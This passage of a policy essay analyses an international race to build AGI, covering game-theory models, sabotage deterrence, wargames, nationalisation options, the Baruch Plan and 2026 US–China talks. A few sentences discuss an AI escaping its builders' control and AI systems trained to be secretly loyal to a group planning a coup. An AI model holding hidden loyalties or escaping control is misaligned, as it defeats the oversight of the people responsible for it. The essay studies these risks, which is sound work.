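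At RAND, an American policy research organisation, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, put both games into one model. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still has a chance *x* of being first, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

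*(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c*

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 20%, the gain is 1.8. If *c* is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If *c* is 3, they are in a coordination game, and a country should stay cautious if it thinks its rival is at least 60% likely to do the same (1.8 divided by 3).

The gap between *A* and *B* matters as much as the danger. If Jeffrey Ding is right that the countries that spread general-purpose technologies most widely benefit most from them, then a country loses little by coming second, and even a modest risk makes restraint worthwhile. People who expect the first AGI to settle the balance of power would have to assume a much larger *c* to reach the same conclusion.

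Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. In the meantime each earns something from ordinary AI progress: *C* if both are cautious, and *F* for a country that accelerates alone. If *p* is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, and each country picks one pace and keeps to it, caution is stable when

*((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F*

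In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 0.8. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the payoff from caution only needs to be about 0.09 higher per round than the payoff from accelerating. If the chance is 50%, it needs to be 0.8 higher. An agreement that holds while AGI seems far away can therefore fail as AGI gets closer, which is roughly what Levin and Maas feared would happen on the runway.

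However, the model leaves out the main purpose of a sprint, which is to get AGI sooner. Accelerating changes who gets AGI first, but *p* stays the same. A state that could shorten the wait from ten years to three would have an extra reason to accelerate, and its rival would have less time to notice. The model also lets countries punish a cheat by accelerating themselves, but they can only do that if they detect the cheating, and a programme inside existing data centres would be hard to detect.

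Other models reach compatible results. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyses a series of games and finds that adding risks that build up over time could create the conditions for cooperation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe would have to be before a state preferred to pause. It assumes a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins, and measures the severity of catastrophe against the benefit of winning safely, which is set at 1. Its formulas give the following thresholds for two evenly matched states when the winner takes everything.

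| Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0.1) | Cost above 1.6 | Cost above 8.9 |
| Moderate (0.2) | Cost above 0.8 | Cost above 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, the states are in a trust dilemma. The thresholds rise as uncertainty falls, because extra effort then leads to victory more reliably. This is another way a clear roadmap would encourage racing.

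When one state is ahead, it may pause while the follower races. Suppose uncertainty is moderate, a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good, and the leader has a 73% chance of winning if both pause. The leader should then pause whatever the follower does, and the follower should race in the hope of overtaking it. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of risky technologies, finds that a weak or only moderately hostile follower does not use a risky technology until it has caught up, so the danger comes mainly from followers that are both capable and very hostile. In *The IAEA Solution*, a follower can sometimes agree not to pursue one technology in return for the leader's other discoveries.

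In Roussel and colleagues' model, one of the two states that pause still wins in the end, with full safety, so the "pause" is milder than the word suggests. Their paper has not gone through peer review, and two of the seven researchers hold posts at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025. They also argue that growing fear of losing control is bringing a moratorium closer, but one piece of their evidence is President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which his successor cancelled.

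### Why knowing more can be dangerous

These models treat caution as a choice between two options. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an earlier and influential paper, instead lets each team choose any level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team also has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects who wins much more than skimping on safety does.

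A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases, in which teams know no one's capability (including their own), only their own, or every team's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity | μ | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities public |
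|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In the table, teams that know nothing about capabilities are never less safe than informed teams, and are usually much safer. They have to choose their precautions for an average opponent. When capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety at its lead divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 1 or more lets it be completely safe, but a lead of 0.1 leaves it with a tenth of full safety and a 90% chance of disaster. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, so public information can be safer than private information, as in the third row.

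Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. With an enmity of 1, a μ of 2 and no information, two teams are completely safe, but five have a 60% chance of disaster. This is an argument for merging labs, though merging all the American ones would still leave the rivalry with China.

Armstrong and colleagues point out that AI developers could be unsure of their own capability because they knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI was or which routes would lead there. The measure of distance to the runway that Levin and Maas wanted would reduce that uncertainty, so in this model it could make teams already in a race more careless.

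The result depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a two-state version. The chance that state 1 wins is

*e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))*

where *k* is each state's capability minus its safety, *m* measures how decisive a lead is, and *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. With a lead of 0.1, state 1 wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if it is 10, and over 99% if it is 50. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is less dangerous than private information unless *m* is high. States that learn they are far apart compete less, and this benefit outweighs the harm when others learn they are close.

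They expect *m* to be low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works, and high when the new technology extends an existing one. If reaching AGI takes only larger AI models, *m* is high, and openness about each side's progress is most dangerous. If AGI needs an undiscovered idea, openness is probably the better policy. Levin and Maas's preference for open discussion is therefore hardest to defend if scaling is enough. But the race model covers only accidents, and states that can see each other's work may be less likely to start racing out of mistaken fear, as the Allies did when they feared a German bomb.

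### The Manhattan Trap

The case for racing to build superintelligence usually assumes that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that rival states are rational and know this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that a race would then be self-defeating.

A decisive advantage over a nuclear power would require a way to prevent nuclear retaliation. A rival that saw a project nearing such an advantage would therefore think its survival was at stake. It might attack data centres or chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. An AI capable of overwhelming the great powers' armed forces would also be a mortal danger to its own builder if it escaped control. Gaining so large a lead probably requires very rapid improvement, which leaves little time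 to develop methods of control. Even a well-controlled system would concentrate power in the country that built it.

Katzke and Futerman see three ways for a state to avoid the danger of war. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, but then there is no race to win. It might hide its progress, though Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely to work. Or its rivals might expect to win themselves, but then the race is too close for anyone to spare time for safety. Espionage creates a similar dilemma, because rivals who can steal the project's results will keep up with it, while rivals who can't steal them will have more reason to attack.

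The argument about secrecy is overstated. A sprint inside existing commercial data centres might leave rivals uncertain, which may make them hesitate to start a war. A government may also start racing before a rival is interested because it expects the rival to become interested later.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state would rationally race. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that China is 20% likely to build it if America doesn't. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. If building also brought a 15% chance of an equally bad war, the combined risk would be more than 23%, above the 20% risk of waiting, and America should wait. Even without the danger of war, it should wait if inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5%. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma,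 and that a way of verifying restraint could keep them out of the race.

Their reasoning is strong against someone who holds both beliefs. As they acknowledge, it is weaker against the more common American view that the country should keep a general lead in technology. A bigger problem is that leaders may believe in the military advantage but not in the loss of control. Such leaders are playing the first game, and would have to be convinced of the danger before any inspection scheme could help. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives a reason for restraint that holds even if the AI stays under control, which is that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

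### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that states would disable a rival's AI project rather than let it succeed. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. In their view, a rival with a much more powerful AI would threaten other states' survival whether it kept control of the AI or lost it. They describe "extreme escalation" as the typical outcome of an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. This is a judgement, since there are no past cases from which to measure how often such a project leads to escalation.

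The threat of sabotage makes a sprint less rewarding. Suppose a lone sprinter in the first game gets 5 if nobody interferes but only 1 if its rival wrecks the project. Once the chance of successful sabotage is above 25%, sprinting alone is worth less on average than the 4 from mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma disappears. But the rival first has to discover the project. If it has an even chance of doing so in time, its sabotage must work more than half the times it tries. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* likewise says that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's work and be able to damage it. It describes escalating steps, from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres.

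The precedents it lists are the Allied sabotage of Germany's wartime programme and later cyberattacks on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. Germany was already at war with the saboteurs, and the other two countries were far weaker than the United States. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, but the government decided against it. States sometimes sabotage dangerous projects, but there is little evidence that they would do so to a nuclear-armed equal in peacetime.

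The nuclear comparison is also weak because MAIM requires a state to strike first, based on a guess about what a rival's computers are doing, whereas mutual assured destruction only requires it to strike back after an unmistakable attack. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned with RAND, considers whether this ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself.

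In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that deterrence is promising because, unlike a race, it would slow both sides down. They add that it could become very unstable. If AI improved surveillance and cyber defence enough to stop covert sabotage, governments could threaten only missile strikes, and each would have to decide whether a training run was worth a war.

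David Abecassis of MIRI wrote in 2025 that the proposal needs changes before it would meet the conditions for deterrence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr evaluated it for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), and Mueller and Mazarr have since supported alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make itself harder to harm and develop defences against AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. It presents this as neither a plan to win the race nor a plan to slow it.

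In the two games, resilience raises the payoff for holding back while the rival sprints. If that payoff rises from 0 to 1.5, holding back becomes the best choice in the second game, however little a state trusts its rival. In the first game, a state should still sprint if it thinks the chance of its rival holding back is more than one in three. The likely outcome is then that one state sprints while the other holds back and withstands the consequences. Resilience could therefore stop a frightened state from joining a race, but it would do much less to stop an ambitious one from starting it. Resilience also has a practical advantage over sabotage, because a government can strengthen its own networks without knowing what its rival is doing.

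### What role-play can add

People in a simulation game can invent their own moves, while a model includes only those its author has thought of. In Intelligence Rising, the best-known game about an AI race, participants play the leaders of governments and technology companies, and facilitators decide how far each side's research advances. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher and several colleagues published observations from 43 games.

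Katzke and Futerman base their claim about war on those observations. Players who were behind regularly entered direct military conflict as a rival approached radically transformative AI. Gruetzemacher and his colleagues expect a real state in that position "will likely feel justified in launching such attacks" unless a treaty already protects its independence. This fits the logic of MAIM, but in the games the fear of sabotage evidently did not always deter the leader.

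These results are suggestive, but the 43 games are not independent tests, because they share designers, facilitators and a basic story in which transformative AI arrives. If the rules make the first such system decisive, a losing team gains nothing by waiting, and it attacks for the same reason that a player sprints in the first game. Players also know that the game ends that day and that nobody will die. Real officials, who have cities to protect, may be far more cautious, as they were over China in 1964.

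Role-play is better at revealing overlooked problems than at predicting war. A team might learn that it has no way to tell its rival that a new data centre is harmless, or that its own company won't follow its instructions. One game is enough to discover such a problem. The share of games that end in war reveals little about the chance of a real one, but designers could make it more informative by running the same scenario with and without a single rule, such as one allowing inspections, and comparing what the players do.

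### What forecasters expect

In October 2025, forecasters on Anthony's Metaculus question estimated that a Manhattan or Apollo project toward AGI would launch in November 2027. If that date is a median, as is usual on the site, they thought a launch by then was about as likely as not. The question can stay open until 2050.

On a related question, 94 people put the chance that the group that develops the first AGI will be part of a government project at 11.2%. On a third question, 58 forecasters thought the developer would most likely be Alphabet (32.7%), OpenAI (23.2%) or Anthropic (18%). Of the three questions, these two come closest to forecasting nationalisation, and the answers suggest that it probably won't happen before AGI.

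The two estimates are compatible because a state can launch a programme and still lose to a company. If the chance of a launch before AGI is at least 50%, and the chance that a government project reaches AGI first is 11.2%, then such a programme would get there first at most about 22% of the time. The comparison is rough because different people answered the two questions. A company working under a secret contract might also take part in a crash programme without being counted as part of a government project.

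A forecast like this also needs a clear definition of a launch. Less than a month after the October 2025 estimate, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which was compared to the Manhattan Project but had neither its budget nor the aim of building AGI. A forecaster who accepted that comparison as evidence of a launch would have given an earlier date than one who required spending of 0.4% of GDP. Asking whether federal spending on frontier training runs will exceed, say, $30 billion in a single year would avoid arguments about wording, but it would miss a government that took over a private lab and used its existing computers.

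## What a centralised programme would change for states and labs

A government could take control of an AI lab without buying it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalisation" can obscure as much as it clarifies. People use it for arrangements that would put very different people in charge of the models, the staff and the chips.

### Forms of state control

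The table describes typical versions of six arrangements. A real programme could mix them.

| Form | Models | Staff | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy, such as tax breaks or cheap power | The company decides what to train and sell | Work for the company | The company buys or rents them |
| Contract | The company owns them, and the state uses some on agreed terms | Work for the company, some with security clearances | The company controls most of them |
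| Soft nationalisation | The company owns them, but officials can delay or restrict them | Work for the company under state security rules | The company owns them, but officials can redirect orders |
| Public–private consortium | A joint board decides | Companies lend them to the project | Members pool them |
| Full state ownership | The state decides | Work for the state or its contractors | The state owns them |
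| International project | A treaty body decides | Come from the member countries | Members share them, probably across several sites |

The research group Convergence Analysis described the third of these in *Soft nationalization* (2024). The group expects the American government to add controls one at a time as its security concerns grow, and to nationalise labs only as a last resort. In reply to a reader, one of its researchers added that owning frontier AI differs from controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control. For example, it might insist on guarding a model from spies without wanting to set subscription prices.

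Control over chips could turn soft nationalisation into something close to full state ownership. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a president could use the Defense Production Act to monopolise the computing power needed to train frontier models. The labs would keep their owners, but only the government's project could train such models.

A small shareholding would bring the government money but little control. The R Street Institute cites reports from June 2026 that senior officials had held early talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or a portion of their profits. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of each large AI company, a stake that would probably let it block any decision it disliked.

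*The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, covers the last row of the table. In a podcast about the series, Forethought compares a project led by the United Nations with one run by a coalition, and discusses Intelsat as a model. The United States and its partners founded Intelsat, a satellite consortium, in 1964. Its members invested in a shared commercial network and voted roughly in proportion to their stakes. An AGI project on this model would treat the technology as infrastructure rather than a weapon. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English, but Forethought calls the work unfinished and has no current plans to continue it.

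### The case for a state project

Aschenbrenner forecast heavy government involvement in AGI and thinks it is necessary. In Situational Awareness, he imagines the leading labs merging "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress providing trillions of dollars for chips and power, and democracies forming a coalition. He believes that no startup could withstand an all-out espionage campaign, so building superintelligence in private labs would amount to handing it to the Chinese Communist Party. He also wants a sane chain of command, which he thinks rules out leaving "random CEOs" in charge.

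His other main argument, in the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on why the free world must prevail, is that safety requires a healthy lead. Suppose making a dangerous system safe takes six months. A country 18 months ahead could stop for that long and still be a year ahead, but a country with a three-month lead would end up three months behind.

This works only if the leader is willing to slow down and give up some of its lead. The Manhattan Project didn't slow down when its managers learned that Germany was not close to a bomb, and any programme justified by the need to win will be hard to stop.

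So far Washington has not followed Aschenbrenner's plan. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the essay's forecasts against events up to May 2026 and found that most of the technical ones were holding up. Most of the political ones were not, since the labs had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions in spending and no coalition had formed, though some of the deadlines run to 2027 or later. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that the essay is not really a forecast, and that describing AGI as a matter of national survival makes a dangerous race more likely.

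People on the left reach a similar policy from different premises. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the public to take AI from the few untrustworthy oligarchs who control it. He would use the Defense Production Act to seize it and pay the owners nothing, whereas France paid owners huge sums when it nationalised companies in the 1980s. Current law wouldn't allow this, because the Act no longer lets a president requisition property and the Constitution requires just compensation for property the government takes.

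Ackerman also complains that AI companies are embedding themselves in the "Security State". But a takeover under a defence law would put their models in the hands of the same security officials. He could reply that voters can replace the politicians who command those officials, but not a chief executive. He and Aschenbrenner would disagree about nearly everything else, but both rely on an elected government staying accountable while it controls AGI.

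*National Security Case for AI* (2024), a Vanderbilt University paper, proposes a milder approach in which the government would own and run some cloud computing, data and model development, and regulate private AI companies like public utilities. The paper argues that depending on a few unregulated national champions is itself a security risk. Its plan would add a public project alongside the private ones, increasing state ownership without centralising development.

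### The case against it

Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, opposes outright state ownership and government shareholdings. He describes markets as a process of discovery, in which competing firms find out which ideas work. If the government co-owned AI companies, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. He prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulations.

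How much this matters depends on what is still needed to build AGI. If labs only have to build larger versions of current systems, less is left to discover, and officials could do tolerably well by paying for more computers. If LeCun is right that language models are the wrong method, a single national project built around them would be a very expensive mistake, and there might be no American competitor left to reveal it by succeeding with another method.

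Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the most careful comparison of one project with several. The paper, which is presented as a rough research note, finds the overall effect of centralising very unclear. It tentatively concludes that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

Anyone attempting a coup usually needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and enough of them may refuse to stop it. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove that protection. Forethought thinks a single project would make such a coup easier. Its leaders could keep the best systems to themselves, because they would have no Western competitor with similar ones and no commercial reason to sell them. They could also more easily train those systems to be secretly loyal to a particular person or group, because fewer outsiders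 would have the expertise to detect this. The project would also work so closely with the government that neither would be much of a check on the other.

Forethought also disputes that centralisation is inevitable. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. Suppose a project costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion. Two projects that split the market equally would earn $125 billion each and make a profit, while three would earn about $83 billion each and lose money.

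A company could still pull far ahead by automating its own research. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. A government could also require the leader to sell rivals the parameters of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute. These rules would need a government strong enough to enforce them against a very powerful company.

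### Speed, security, safety and power

| Issue | For one project | Against one project | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race speed | Pooled chips give a longer lead | China may pool its chips too, and bureaucracy is slow | Estimates of pooled compute, but little on how China would respond |
| Security | State protection and fewer systems to defend | A more tempting target | Known thefts and espionage, but no direct comparison |
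| Safety | No domestic competitors to outrun | Nobody competing to look safer or to expose faults | Mostly theoretical models |
| Concentration of power | An elected government in charge | Fewer independent checks | History on secrecy, argument on coups |

Berg and Ho estimated that pooling American compute would bring the largest training run forward by about a year. Suppose America starts nine months ahead and gains that full year, so its lead grows to 21 months. If China responds by pooling its own chips and gains eight months, the lead falls to 13. If bureaucracy then delays the American project by six months, the lead falls to seven, which is less than the original nine. Both countries would also reach AGI sooner than they would have otherwise. The result depends mostly on China's response. Apollo drew the Soviet Union into the Moon race, which is a reason to expect some response, but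 one case isn't enough to estimate its size.

Centralising could also make theft more or less likely, because a single project would be better guarded but might attract more attempts. If several separate labs face a total of four serious attempts to steal a model, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one theft is 34%. A single project might halve the chance to 5% per attempt, but if its importance attracted twelve attempts, the chance of at least one theft would rise to 46%. Forethought thinks centralising is more likely to keep models from minor thieves than from China, which would try harder. Known spying cases show that private labs are vulnerable, but spies also stole secrets from Los Alamos despite its guards.

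In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, fewer teams usually means fewer accidents. Forethought accepts that competition tempts labs to cut corners, but points out that it can also reward them for publishing safety research, scrutinising competitors' systems and selling safer products. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Pausing might also be politically harder for a project founded to beat China, even if it had a comfortable lead.

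There is better evidence on how secrecy affects a government. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how Leslie Groves was first responsible for building factories, then gradually took on scientific research, weapon design, intelligence and a part in high-level policy. He won arguments by pointing out that his opponents didn't know the secrets. He persuaded President Truman that the American monopoly on the bomb would last a long time. Secrecy rules kept Vannevar Bush and others from properly arguing their view that the Soviet Union would catch up much sooner. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949.

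Military planners also didn't know how many atomic bombs the United States had, because the number was kept secret from them. One plan in January 1946 called for 196 bombs, including reserves, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year. Groves's career is good evidence that a secret programme distorts decisions. It is only weak evidence that one would lead to a coup, since he did not become a dictator and Congress handed the programme to a civilian commission in 1946.

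### What would change inside the labs

Levin and Maas expected a sprint to bring rule changes, and those on immigration might hurt a lab the most. The American government normally gives security clearances only to citizens, and the labs depend heavily on foreign researchers. A classified project could shut many of them out, and some would take what they know to a competitor.

Such rules can also misfire. Frisch and Peierls had time to think about a uranium bomb in 1940 partly because Britain kept German and Austrian refugees out of its radar research. The Manhattan Project later relied on refugees for some of its most important physics. A sensible programme would make exceptions, but each one would take time and worry security officials.

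Merging labs would also force competitors to share the trade secrets that make their companies valuable. Shareholders would want to know who would own the combined methods and how much shareholders would be paid. After the war, Congress banned patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons but let inventors ask a board for compensation. AI methods are harder to treat this way, because the same training technique may improve both a cyberweapon and a customer-service program.

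The labs already publish little about how they build their models, so a state programme would reduce that openness less than it would have in 2020. The larger loss would probably be in safety research. Today a university group or an independent tester can examine a commercial model and publish what it finds, even if the company dislikes the result. A classified project might give a few outsiders much better access, but they would need permission to share their findings. Other labs might then repeat a mistake that the project had already discovered.

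Forethought expects the rest of the world to have less access to advanced AI under a single project. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 supports this expectation. According to Leicht, officials used export controls, the strongest tool available at short notice, without seriously considering the effect on allies. A government could, however, write guarantees of access into the project's rules.

### The Baruch Plan

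Governments have tried once to put a dangerous new technology under international control after a secret programme produced it. In September 1944, Bush and James Conant, another senior science official, warned that other countries could catch up with the United States within about four years, and that too much secrecy could start an arms race. They proposed sharing scientific information and setting up international inspections.

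By March 1946 a group of experts that included Robert Oppenheimer had written a detailed plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. Under it, a United Nations authority would own the world's uranium and do all the dangerous work, though countries could still run power stations. The authority would spread its plants around the world, so that if it collapsed, no country would be left with all of them.

Truman then appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan. Baruch proposed ending the Security Council veto on atomic matters and demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. As a first step, the Soviet Union would have to reveal its resources, while the United States kept its bombs and could still back out. The Soviets countered with a plan to destroy all atomic bombs within three months and keep the veto. In December 1946 ten countries voted for Baruch's plan,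 but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. Stalin had already committed to a Soviet bomb, and by the middle of 1946 both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda. Even with goodwill, any plan had to proceed in stages, and each stage favoured one side. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to aim if they decided to attack. Both countries kept working on the bomb throughout the talks, and the number of weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

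Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that it might have had a chance in very different circumstances, for example if the two powers had been equally strong, because a balanced bargain would then have been easier to find. If that is right, Aschenbrenner's healthy lead would make a bargain harder to find, because a country that is far ahead has more to give up and its rival has less to offer.

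This is only one case, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that AI differs in many ways, for instance because private companies lead its development. They also find grounds for hope. International ownership of uranium would normally have sounded absurd, but it became the basis of an official American proposal within a year of Hiroshima, partly because scientists campaigned for it.

Maas drew other lessons from nuclear arms control in his 2019 article *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* He argued that international norms can slow the spread of a weapon, and that organised communities of experts can help bring about agreements. He also warned that complex military systems have accidents that nobody can foresee, so promising "meaningful human control" is not enough to make them safe. A state programme that forbade its scientists to talk to foreign colleagues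 would weaken those expert communities.

### Calls to slow down

In 2026 many people inside the industry asked for more cooperation, although Levin and Maas had predicted that cooperation would erode once governments believed they could sprint to AGI. According to Fist and colleagues, the lab employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called on governments to pace frontier development. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed placing independent evaluators inside labs, coordinating the industry's speed, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same, which is a small example of the competition over safety that Forethought hoped for.

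In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, said in an essay that he could hardly imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari shared the essay and called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

The companies' motives are mixed, because a rule that slows everyone down also protects whoever is ahead. Levin and Maas describe labs as revealing how close AGI is and governments as deciding whether to race. They did not discuss labs trying to influence that decision, as some of the people closest to the technology have done here.

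### What Trump and Xi agreed

At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. Both governments confirmed this, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Neither government promised to slow AI development. Trump said that America led by at least a year and that he would rather not share more with China, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". His reasoning resembles that of American officials who wanted to protect the atomic monopoly in 1946.

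Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They promised greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for stable relations, according to the Chinese government's account, reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Days after the meeting, the White House had still not published its own account. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, adds that Xi wanted the two countries to make sure AI always stays under human control, though this was not a joint commitment.

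Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed more, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints his words beside the vaguer Chinese version. VOA points out that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

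According to their governments' written accounts, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding that Bessent described would cover far more, but without a text, outsiders cannot tell which decisions count as "major" or what "involved" requires. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation could count as involved. Maas's warning about accidents would apply even if there were a clear text.

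The two governments meanwhile competed over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the rule is meant to stop Chinese firms from using them through data centres in other countries. Trump said that Nvidia's Blackwell chips might go to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. He also told other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that America opposed any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence. What he says may matter less from January, when the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress.

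This record neither confirms nor refutes the prediction that cooperation will erode. The two governments have cooperated where they had little to give up and competed over the most valuable input. Levin and Maas described much the same situation in 2020, before there was any sign of a runway. An incident channel is weak evidence of restraint, because even states in an all-out race want to avoid an accidental war. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, in the middle of the nuclear arms race. An agreement to limit training runs or admit inspectors would be much stronger evidence, because a government planning a sprint would have to give something up.

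### What governments could prepare

Fist and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm, so they look for preparations that make sense either way. Their proposals should have little downside, or bring clear benefits, even if AI never automates its own research. They should not put cautious labs or countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that a few companies could exploit. For example, a government could decide in advance what level of automated research would be dangerous. If a lab passed that level, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computers from the riskiest research to safety, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues also recommend developing ways to verify agreements between countries that don't trust each other, and technologies that help society withstand AI-driven disruption.

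Other preparations would be useful whether or not a government later centralised AI development. Forethought recommends research on protecting models from theft and on detecting secret loyalties. It also suggests that a central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share its models with many companies that would adapt and sell them. If there were several projects, it suggests that each could need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

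Zaidi and Dafoe's history suggests deciding early who will be allowed to know what. Congress could insist that a secret programme include scientists with the right to take their disagreements to the president, so that no single official controls the estimates of how far ahead a rival is. American and Chinese officials could work out a sequence of mutual concessions now, while neither side has AGI to give up. Testing the incident channel with a simulated accident before a real one happens would also help.

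A legislature could also set conditions for stopping a crash AGI programme, which the Manhattan Project lacked. Congress, for example, could give the programme a fixed term and require a new vote if intelligence showed that its rival was not racing.
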